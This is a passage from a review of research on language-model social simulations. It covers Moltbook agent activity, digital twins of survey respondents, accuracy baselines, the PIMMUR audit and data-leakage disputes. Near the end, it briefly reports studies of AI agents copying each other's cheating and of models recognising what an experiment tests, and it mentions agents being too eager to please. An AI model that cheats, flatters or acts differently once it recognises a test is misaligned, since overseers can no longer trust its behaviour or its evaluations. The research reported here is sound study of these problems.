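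In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate autonomous posts from human ones by their timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person's prompts would make the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.30.

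Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous because they scored below 0.5, and 54.8% as human-influenced because they scored above 1.0. The other 29.9% were unclear. None of the six viral topics that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous account. Posts about "my human", for example, echoed a phrase in the site's instructions. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments, almost entirely on one day, and often commented on the same post within seconds of each other.

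The classification probably finds human influence too often. An agent's heartbeat wakes it on schedule, but the agent may decide not to post. If it posts at random on a share p of its visits, its coefficient is √(1 − p). It must then post on more than three quarters of its visits to score below 0.5, and an agent that posts on half of them scores 0.71 and counts as unclear. A long outage can raise even a perfectly regular agent's coefficient above 1.0 if the gap counts as an interval. The classification can also miss human influence, because a person can write opinions into an agent's instructions and let the agent post them on schedule.

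Li mainly checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which suggests that people came back first. But the paper also attributes a rise in autonomous accounts over the following days to agents that resumed before their owners did. These explanations contradict each other, so the check offers limited support for the method. The percentages are best treated as rough evidence that people were behind much of what made Moltbook famous.

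The agents also seemed to have little effect on one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, examined whether an agent's next ten posts became more like its most upvoted previous posts and less like its least upvoted ones. The average change was about zero, and shuffling the votes at random barely changed the results. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more similar to it. The most influential accounts changed from day to day, so no lasting leaders emerged.

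Li, Li and Zhou assumed that no people were involved, which the evidence on timing and security contradicts. An account that advertises a cryptocurrency on its owner's orders would ignore votes even if its model tended to respond to social feedback. Their measures also compare the topics and wording of posts, so they could miss an agent that changed its view on a topic but kept writing about it in the same way.

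Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, followed Moltbook for 40 days and collected 1.3 million posts. They found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. They attribute much of this to the harness, in which an agent downloaded a checklist from the site at each heartbeat and worked through it. They compared archived versions of these instructions with the agents' behaviour and found that limits on posting had an immediate effect, but agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the site made it a step in the checklist.

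They also describe the agents as having no persistent memory between sessions, whereas Li, Li and Zhou list agent memory as one of the features that set Moltbook apart from earlier societies. Memory probably varied between agents, because owners could configure them as they liked. This matters a great deal for interpreting the results, because an agent that keeps no record of its votes and replies cannot learn from them. Smallville's program, by contrast, looked up what a character remembered about a neighbour before it generated each line of their conversation.

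## Agents modelled on real people

A *digital twin* is a language model that receives data about one real person and has to answer questions as that person would. Researchers can check whether it does, which is impossible for an invented character such as Smallville's Isabella Rodriguez. Most twins are much simpler than Smallville's characters. The harness puts the person's data into the prompt, adds a question and records the answer. Such a twin has no loop or tools, so it is barely an agent in the engineers' sense, though researchers often call it one.

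### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

The best-known twins come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The lead author, Joon Sung Park, also led the Smallville project. He and his co-authors released the first version in 2024 and revised it in 2026 with a newer model. They made the twins as follows:

1. Each of 1,052 American adults talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. It had 99 scripted questions, starting with the story of the person's life, and improvised about 80 more. The average participant spoke 6,500 words.
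2. The participant answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments.
3. Two weeks later, the participant repeated everything except the interview.
4. The harness gave Claude Opus 5.5 the participant's data and up to four questions at a time, with an instruction to imitate that person.

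Some twins received only demographic facts, such as age, race and political orientation. Others received a short self-description, the participant's survey answers, the interview transcript, or both the survey answers and the transcript. The prompt never included the participant's answer to the question the twin had to predict. The researchers also dropped 27 GSS questions that overlapped too closely with the interview, which left 150.

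### Scoring against a retest

A twin's accuracy on the GSS is the share of questions on which it picks the same option as the person. A twin can't be expected to reach 100%, because people answer inconsistently. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their earlier answers. This *test-retest agreement* is the usual benchmark for twins, since a twin that reached it would match people's answers as often as their own two sets of answers match each other. Few attitudes change in two weeks, so most of the inconsistency probably comes from carelessness or from opinions that were never firm.

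Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the retest agreement. The twins with both interviews and surveys scored 72.8%, and 72.8 / 79.5 is 92%. This sounds close to perfect, but a program that ignores the individual and always gives the sample's commonest answer scores 59.3%, which is already 75% of retest agreement. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance from that baseline to the retest the twins cover:

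```
share of distance = (accuracy - baseline) / (retest - baseline)
                  = (72.8 - 59.3) / (79.5 - 59.3)
                  = 67%
```

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
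| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) recount in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that the headline result in 2024 was that the twins were 85% as accurate as the participants. The equivalent figure for twins built from interviews in the 2026 version is 87%, which is barely different. But when the baseline is included, the same twins cover only half the distance between the baseline and the participants' own accuracy. The table also shows that demographics, which many simulations rely on, are almost useless for predicting an individual's answers to this survey.

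Retest agreement is a benchmark for a twin's accuracy rather than a strict ceiling on it, because both of a person's answers contain noise. Suppose somebody picks one option 90% of the time and another 10%. Two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a twin that always picks the more common option will be right 90% of the time.

A twin's agreement with itself is a different measure from its agreement with the person it models, and a high value is easy to get. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a test-retest reliability of 0.93 for GPT-5.4 as a simulated respondent, compared with 0.78 for people. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a survey about plant-based meat that researchers repeated in three weekly waves. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing people's.

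### What the interviews add

Park and colleagues estimate that an interview transcript states the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a full-time student is unlikely to have a workplace supervisor. Much of the benefit comes from a fairly small amount of interview text. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the agents kept about three quarters of the gain over using demographics.

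The correlation between twins' and participants' personality scores also rose, from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.95 for the retest.

Adding interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in the economic games, where players decide how much money to share, entrust to a stranger or pay into a common pool. With every choice converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.29 for twins with interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the retest gave 0.21. The twins leaned too far towards the choices that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

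An ordinary statistical model using demographics and survey answers scored 72.6% on the GSS, about as well as the best twins built by prompting. However, it had to learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, so it could not handle a question that nobody had answered yet. The main attraction of twins is that they can attempt such questions.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins of real people on new questions. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. For each of the 1,784 people who took part, they gave GPT-4.1 the person's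 earlier answers and had it respond to the new questions.

Their accuracy measure gives credit for near misses:

```
accuracy = 1 - |twin's answer - person's answer| / range of the scale
```

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Even random answers score well on this measure, so the results are not comparable with the GSS percentages. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation across people between their answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. It is high if the people who gave higher answers than others have twins that did the same.

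| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Full twins, built from more than 500 answers, were only 0.002 more accurate than demographic twins, built from 14 facts, and the difference was not statistically significant. The correlation did improve, which can happen without a gain in accuracy. For example, if two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4, their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

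The average twin answer also differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from a survey of ten people chosen at random.

### Distortions

Peng and colleagues group the errors into five kinds:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins were too similar. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to GPT-4.1's answers with no personal data than to the real person's.
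- *Stereotyping.* A full twin's answers were closer to those of a twin with only demographics than to the person's own.
- *Representation bias.* Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- *Ideological bias.* Twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
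- *Hyper-rationality.* Twins showed near-perfect knowledge on factual questions and tended to choose the answers that a textbook would recommend.

People tend to stick with the default option. The twins showed this bias strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Descriptions of the classic experiment were probably in the model's training data, so a twin that reproduces a famous finding may be repeating the literature.

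The 2026 version of Park and colleagues' study measured eight distortions, partly in response to this work. These are five of them:

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two survey answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
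| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Lean towards the most profitable choice in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Demographic twins behave like caricatures. For example, knowing that one is conservative is enough to predict most of its other opinions. Richer data closed about half of the gap on seven of the eight measures but did not reduce hyper-rationality, the eighth. It also reversed the first of Peng and colleagues' distortions. Demographic twins agreed more often with a generic simulation (75%) than with the real person (61%), while twins given interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%).

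The remaining errors are large enough to mislead researchers planning experiments. The number of participants an experiment needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size. A researcher who planned a study with the better twins and relied on an effect estimate 4.9 times too large would recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the participants needed.

### Why the two studies disagree

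Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 version of Park's study calculated its correlation across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure just by reflecting which statements most people agree with. A correlation across people removes this advantage, and researchers need it to find out who is more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product.

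Ahn and colleagues show how much this matters by splitting each answer into four parts:

```
answer = average answer to the question
       + the person's general tendency to answer high or low
       + the person's particular response to this question
       + noise
```

Some Twin-2K-500 participants had answered the same questions twice, so noise can be separated from the other sources of variation in their answers. Of the variation around the average answers, 39% was noise, 6% was the person's general tendency and 55% was their response to the particular question, such as liking jazz more than most people do. The digital twins recovered about a tenth of this last part, while a person's own earlier answer recovered 58%. An earlier study had found the twins' accuracy encouraging compared with the retest. Ahn and colleagues calculated that the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, but that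 predicting the average answer for everybody reached 92.6%.

The average answer also beat the model's predictions in the other three datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. Those datasets did not include Park and colleagues' data, where the twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. So the choice of measure cannot explain the whole disagreement.

The questions themselves probably explain more. The GSS is a famous survey whose results have been published for decades, and Park and colleagues' survey twins predicted some GSS answers from others. Peng and colleagues' questions were mostly new and often had little to do with the 500 earlier ones. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The best correlation across people was 0.59, three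 times Peng and colleagues' average, although the twins ran on open-weight models. Within the Twin-2K-500 data, too, Ahn and colleagues found that the twins captured far more of people's particular responses on policy questions than on the rest.

The kind of data seems to matter less than its relevance. Interviews and surveys were equally useful for the GSS, so a lack of interviews probably did not limit Peng and colleagues' twins. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data and up to 650 people's answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 earlier answers apparently contained only limited information about the new ones. Less relevant data can be almost useless. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three open-weight models people's social media posts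 and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the models were least reliable for people with very high or very low scores.

The effect of the choice of model is harder to determine. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but neither beat GPT-4.1, whose correlation rose to 0.23 at its best setting. But in Park and colleagues' study, twins with interviews and surveys reached 86% of retest agreement in an earlier version, cited by Kinzinger and Hartmann, and 92% in the current one. The switch from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 may account for some of that rise. The obvious next test would be to run Opus 5.5 on Peng and colleagues' questions, which none of these studies did.

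### Replacing human participants

Even an imperfect twin would be valuable if it let researchers recruit fewer people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested this with a statistical method that never treats a twin's answer as a person's. The method starts from the twins' average over a large group, then corrects it using a smaller group in which both the people and their twins have answered:

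```
estimate = λ × average twin answer in the large group
         + average of (person's answer - λ × twin's answer) in the small group

λ = how much weight the twins get, from 0 to 1
```

The correction removes any consistent bias, such as twins always answering one point too high. But the twins make the estimate more precise only if they predict which people will answer above or below the average. If r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, the twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most r². A correlation of 0.20 therefore reduces the number of participants needed by at most 4%, however many twins are used.

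Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, with twins running on GPT-4.1-mini. The median correlation within each experimental condition was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. They then simulated studies that had recruited only 90% of the intended participants. The twins would need a correlation of about 0.32 to make up for the missing 10%, and they never did so in 500 simulated shortfalls for each of the 12 full-sized experiments.

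One of these experiments tested whether the wording of a choice changes people's decisions. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins looked excellent by the usual standard. But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins gave no information about which people would answer higher than others who saw the same wording.

Newer models helped only a little. In a second test, Wang and colleagues chose questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, since a person's party should help predict their answers. Of six models, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22, and the largest reduction in variance was 6.9%. By the same formula, the German twins' correlation of 0.59 would allow a reduction of up to 35%, so twins might be worth using for questions close to the data used to build them. Researchers would still need real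 answers to find out whether a new question is close enough.

### Public opinion

Pollsters mostly want averages, which do not require a twin to match any individual. Even so, Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports for the Pew Research Center that surveys of digital twins estimated the public mood badly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In a companion piece, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. These errors are to be expected from twins that vary too little and reproduce stereotypes.

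Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated polls with real ones in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* and found that the simulation was also more accurate on familiar questions. It came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, two questions pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, which are usually the kind a company has when deciding whether to pay for a survey, it was off by as much as 12.8 points.

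### Commercial interests

Verasight, which published this comparison, sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from a negative result. Far more money depends on a positive one. Park and two of his co-authors, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour. A fourth author owns shares in Simile, and a fifth co-founded a similar company. Park and colleagues disclose all this and state that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, though the revisions came later. The participants' consent allows only academic use of their data.

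Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. Its clients include Deloitte and the pharmacy chain CVS, which used 400,000 twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Taking medicine is a behaviour, and the academic twins showed no benefit from richer data in the economic games, the only real behaviour in that study. The games are very different from taking pills, so the result gives CVS a reason to check findings from the twins on real patients, but doesn't show that the findings are wrong. Established pollsters are also entering the market, including YouGov (2026), which promotes its own digital twins.

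Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%, but these figures mean little without the measure and the baseline. On the GSS, agents that matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers on a retest would have an accuracy of about 67.6%. That is only 41% of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to the accuracy of people's own retests.

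## Whether simulated groups behave like human groups

Accurate digital twins would not necessarily make a realistic society. Each twin answers questions alone, while the members of a group react to each other, so one agent's mistake can change what the others do. Conversely, agents that are wrong about individuals can produce the right average if their errors cancel out.

Researchers' claims about simulated groups vary widely in strength. The weakest is that a simulation looks plausible, as Smallville did to the people who rated its characters. A stronger claim is that it reproduces a known human pattern, such as the way cooperation tends to decline when people play the same game repeatedly. The strongest is that it predicts something nobody has measured yet, which is what a government would need from a simulation of a new tax. Evidence for a weaker claim does little to support a stronger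 one. A model can write a believable conversation about a tax without predicting who would avoid paying it, and it may reproduce a famous experiment because the result was in its training data.

### How researchers check their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 papers that used interacting language-model agents to simulate human behaviour. In 22 of them, the main check was a judgement of whether the results looked right, and 15 had no other kind of check. Another language model sometimes made that judgement. Roughly half of the papers included some objective comparison with outside evidence. The search for papers ended in March 2025. One person classified all the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain.

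Larooij and Törnberg's standard is *operational validity*, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. For example, if a simulation is meant to show how a social media site's ranking system affects arguments, the agents need to share and reply to posts as people do, but a realistic writing style hardly matters. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, similarly argue that researchers should measure realism in the setting for which they fitted the simulation.

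### Different rules with the same result

A simulation that matches human data well can still mislead, because many different rules for individual behaviour can produce the same group pattern. This problem is older than language models. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling used a model to show that neighbourhoods can become segregated just because residents prefer neighbours like themselves. But discriminatory lending can also segregate a city, so his model shows only that residents' preferences are a possible cause.

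A simulation that matches only a group's average behavior could wrongly predict how the group would respond to an intervention. For example, two groups of 100 people might both cooperate about 40% of the time in a repeated game, but in the first group each person cooperates at random 40% of the time, while in the second 40 people always cooperate and 60 never do. If each group expels the 20 members who cooperated least, cooperation stays at about 40% in the first group but rises to 50% in the second.

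Researchers can read the rules they wrote for a traditional simulation, but a language model's rules are hidden in its weights. Li and Tao (2026) point out in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that many different ways of making a decision can lead to equally plausible text. They add that the environment may determine the outcome more than the agents do, as the ranking formula can in OASIS.

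### Similar averages, different individuals

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found this kind of mismatch when they repeated a large human experiment with agents. Each player played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, and two defectors earned nothing. If only one player defected, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. The prompts called the two choices green and brown to make the game harder for the models to recognise.

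Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers continued with a version of Llama 4 because it came closest to the human results on a regular grid of 625 players. Cooperation among its agents fell over the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. This choice of model explains some of the agreement, but the pattern also appeared on an irregular network, which the researchers had not used to choose the model.

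The table compares how often individuals cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation across players, in percentage points. In two conditions, players got new neighbours every round:

| Network | People's average | Agents' average | People's spread | Agents' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Irregular network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, new neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
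| Irregular, new neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The agents' averages were within 4 to 9 points of people's, but in three of the four conditions the agents varied far less than people did. They also reacted differently to their neighbours. On the grid, agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way to people. For agents that had just cooperated, the chance of cooperating again differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random cut this error to 25 points, so part of the error probably arose because the agents were more consistent than people.

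Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that such a simulation might help forecast an average under conditions close to the original experiment. It would be a poor guide to what happens when the incentives change, because that depends on the rules the agents got wrong.

### Good starts and wrong endings

Simulated averages can also diverge from human ones as a game goes on. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open-weight models on well-known experiments and fixed in advance how close a result had to be to count as a match. In one experiment, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each player. The group earns most when everybody contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own points.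 People typically give about half their points at first and around 15% by the tenth round.

Eight of the 11 models with complete results matched people's first contribution, but none matched their last. Seven models gave more at the end than at the start, and three gave the same amount. Contributions from a simple program that gives when others give fell from 48% to 7%, much closer to the human decline. Even the first-round matches may be weak evidence that the models reproduce human behavior. Two of the eight models gave almost exactly half in every run, which is an obvious choice even without information about what people do.

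People also contribute more when they can pay to punish those who give little. But this option significantly lowered final contributions for four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment. A researcher who tested a system of fines on those agents could have recommended the opposite of what works for people.

Some results depended on details that should not matter. Listing the same two options in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 58 percentage points. Average human cooperation rates in that game range from 20% to 50% in published studies, and all 12 models tested fell outside this range.

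All of these models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so frontier models may do better. But size alone did not reliably help. The largest Qwen3 model came closest to people's choices in a game of strategic reasoning but was contributing nothing by the last round of the common-pool game.

### The PIMMUR audit

A simulation can also match a human pattern because its instructions contain the answer. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examined 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six requirements:

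| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have varied backgrounds | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to summaries supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
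| Realism | Researchers compare the results with real human data | 36.1% |

The percentages exclude studies that reported too little detail to judge. 91.1% of studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 met all six.

To test for unawareness, the auditors gave the studies' instructions to six frontier models, which recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases. Classic economic games were the easiest to recognise. In a pilot, older models recognised the experiment in 50.8% of cases. This suggests that the problem grows as models improve, although the pilot covered a different set of 39 papers.

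The same six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as pushing agents towards the expected result. This figure is much less certain, because GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%, and the models' agreement with human judges was moderate at best. The models often flagged ordinary personality descriptions, which agents need in order to differ from each other.

A study can break a principle without affecting its result, and recognising an experiment may not change how a model behaves, so the audit does not show that nine in ten findings are false. To find out how much the flaws matter, the auditors repeated five of the experiments with better designs.

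### Friends, enemies and balance theory

One of the five experiments concerned balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in the 1940s. Three people are in balance if they are all friends, or if two friends share an enemy. They are out of balance if one person is friends with two people who are enemies. According to the theory, people try to resolve this tension, for example by taking sides. The experiment also used a later version, which counts three mutual enemies as balanced.

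In the original experiment, each agent received a prompt listing all the relationships among three agents and answered whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. All six frontier models identified what this design was testing, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When the auditors ran this design, 60.7% of the groups were balanced.

They then gave the agents varied profiles and removed the list of relationships, so the agents had to work out who liked whom from their group discussion. The share of balanced groups fell to 34.4%. An agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the conflict but stayed friends with both. When they tested each change separately, the discussion had almost no effect, while varied profiles lowered the share by 14 points and hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered it by 26 points.

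Even the original result may have been weak evidence for balance. If each of the three relationships were friendly or hostile at random, the group would be balanced 62.5% of the time, because five of the eight possible combinations are balanced. Compared with that rate, the first design showed no tendency towards balance, and the second showed a tendency against it. The chance level would be lower if friendships could be one-sided.

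The auditors compared two simulations and showed that the apparent balance depended on how the prompt presented the task. They did not run the experiment with people, so their result does not show that the new design is closer to human behaviour. The agents' reluctance to drop a friend may just be another case of the politeness that Park and colleagues noticed in Smallville.

Three of the other experiments also gave different results. In a simulation of fake news, for example, the original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Removing that instruction cut the share of agents who believed the false story from 56.1% to 32.8%. But in the fifth experiment, which simulated a growing social network, the main finding held. A few agents still gained far more friends than the rest, even when newcomers chose friends by talking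 to other agents, without seeing how popular those agents were.

### Whether agents recall their conventions

The best-known dispute about recalled results is about conventions, such as which word a group uses for something. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the software repeatedly paired agents at random, and each agent picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they chose different names. The agents saw only their own recent rounds, and the prompt did not mention a wider population. Even so, whole populations settled on a single name.

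Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the models may have been reproducing training data about such games. They described the set-up to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge. The outcome alone is therefore not enough to tell whether such agents form a convention or reproduce a result from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the software limited an agent's options to the matched name after each success, which makes later agreement more likely.

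The experimenters replied in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When they questioned the models further, every model took the game to have only two players. The best strategy for two players is to keep the first name that works, but in a population this can prevent agreement because different pairs may settle on different names. The agents must therefore have adapted to the partners they met. In some runs, a small group that always used a different name overturned an established convention, and some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a convention without any such group. A memorised script that ends in agreement does not easily explain either result.

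Bin Tareaf's benchmark offers a partial test. With 24 agents and ten names, six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest the software could detect one. Records for five of these models show that the agents had agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. When each agent saw the names in a different order, the five models needed 75 to 129 interactions. They still tended to settle on the same name as before, so the agents shared a preference for that name as well as for the top of the list.

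This supports Flint Ashery and colleagues' view that interaction plays a part, since the agents with shuffled lists had to resolve some disagreements. But copies of one model start with so much in common that they have far fewer disagreements to resolve than strangers do. A standard simulation with simple rule-following agents took about 2,076 interactions. In human experiments, a committed minority overturns a convention once it makes up 21% to 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate this threshold for seven models, of which two switched at 20% and five needed at least 30%.

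A bargaining game provides stronger evidence of recall. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often turn down offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. Qwen3-32B then rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the human threshold even though rejecting those two offers would have earned it more points. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the test with reasoning training, rejected nearly all offers below 40 and accepted the rest.

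### Predicting results that nobody has seen

If a model correctly predicts a result that did not exist when it was trained, it cannot be recalling that result. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases part of its defence of simulations on such predictions. It cites a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which GPT-4 estimated how much each treatment would change people's average response. After adjustment for measurement error, the estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.91. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that some of the experiments were unpublished.

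Members of the public reached 0.84 on the same task, so many of the effects were easy to guess. As Anthis and colleagues acknowledge, the study did not report how well GPT-4 predicted the results that people found hard to predict, which scientists would most like to know in advance.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, ran a more demanding test. They started with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars and receive what they ask for. A player who requests exactly one dollar less than the other also gets a 20-dollar bonus. A player who ignores the other asks for 20, one who expects this asks for 19, and one who thinks a step further asks for 18. Manning and Horton wrote prompts for agents that reason to different depths, then found the mixture of agents that best matched a sample of fewer than 200 human choices.

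Months later, they generated 883,320 new games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, the agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without the special prompts. They also beat two standard methods from game theory, by factors of 1.38 and 1.48. Because the games were drawn at random, the result should hold across the whole set, almost none of which could have been in the training data. The theory behind the prompts was important, since agents based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched one version of the original game but failed on others.

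This is a success at the strongest kind of claim, but it concerns people's first choice in a new game, before they have seen what anyone else does. Bin Tareaf's models also did best on opening moves. The evidence on interaction is less encouraging. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models repeat experiments from operations management, and the expected effects were less likely to appear in experiments with several interacting participants. In the hardest case, four customers decided in turn whether to buy a product with a delivery delay. If some customers know how good the product is, a short wait can be a bad sign, because it suggests that those customers chose not to buy. None of the models reproduced all of that experiment's findings.

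Anthis and colleagues recommend simulation mainly for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm. A researcher could try 50 versions of an experiment on agents, then run the most promising one with people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) likewise describes simulations as mainly useful for finding patterns and generating hypotheses. These uses are reasonable as long as somebody tests the hypotheses on people. Anthis and colleagues also suggest using pilots to estimate the size of effects, which seems riskier, since even the better digital twins exaggerated effects almost fivefold.

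"LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method" argues that the remaining problems, including agents that are too similar or too eager to please, can be solved. It suggests, among other things, asking a model to predict how people would respond, as an expert would, instead of asking it to play a person. Michael Bernstein, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Simile and so has a financial interest in the method.

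### AI agents as the subject

Some studies of agent populations don't need the agents to behave like people. Vaid's experiments, for example, measured whether AI agents copy each other's cheating, which matters to anyone who runs a team of agents, whether or not people would do the same. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of this kind from its requirements. Knowledge from training is also less of a problem in these studies, because agents in practical use will have the same knowledge.

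Such studies still need to test the models, instructions and harnesses that people use. Researchers also make a mistake when they present a finding about agents as a finding about human society. If the agents in the common-pool game give less when they can punish each other, that could be a useful warning for a company whose agents share a budget, but it doesn't justify abolishing fines for people.

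Flint Ashery and colleagues also found that populations playing the naming game could consistently favour one name even when the agents had shown no preference in individual tests. They call this *collective bias*. A developer who tests agents only one at a time would miss it, so the result matters for AI agents whether or not it applies to people.
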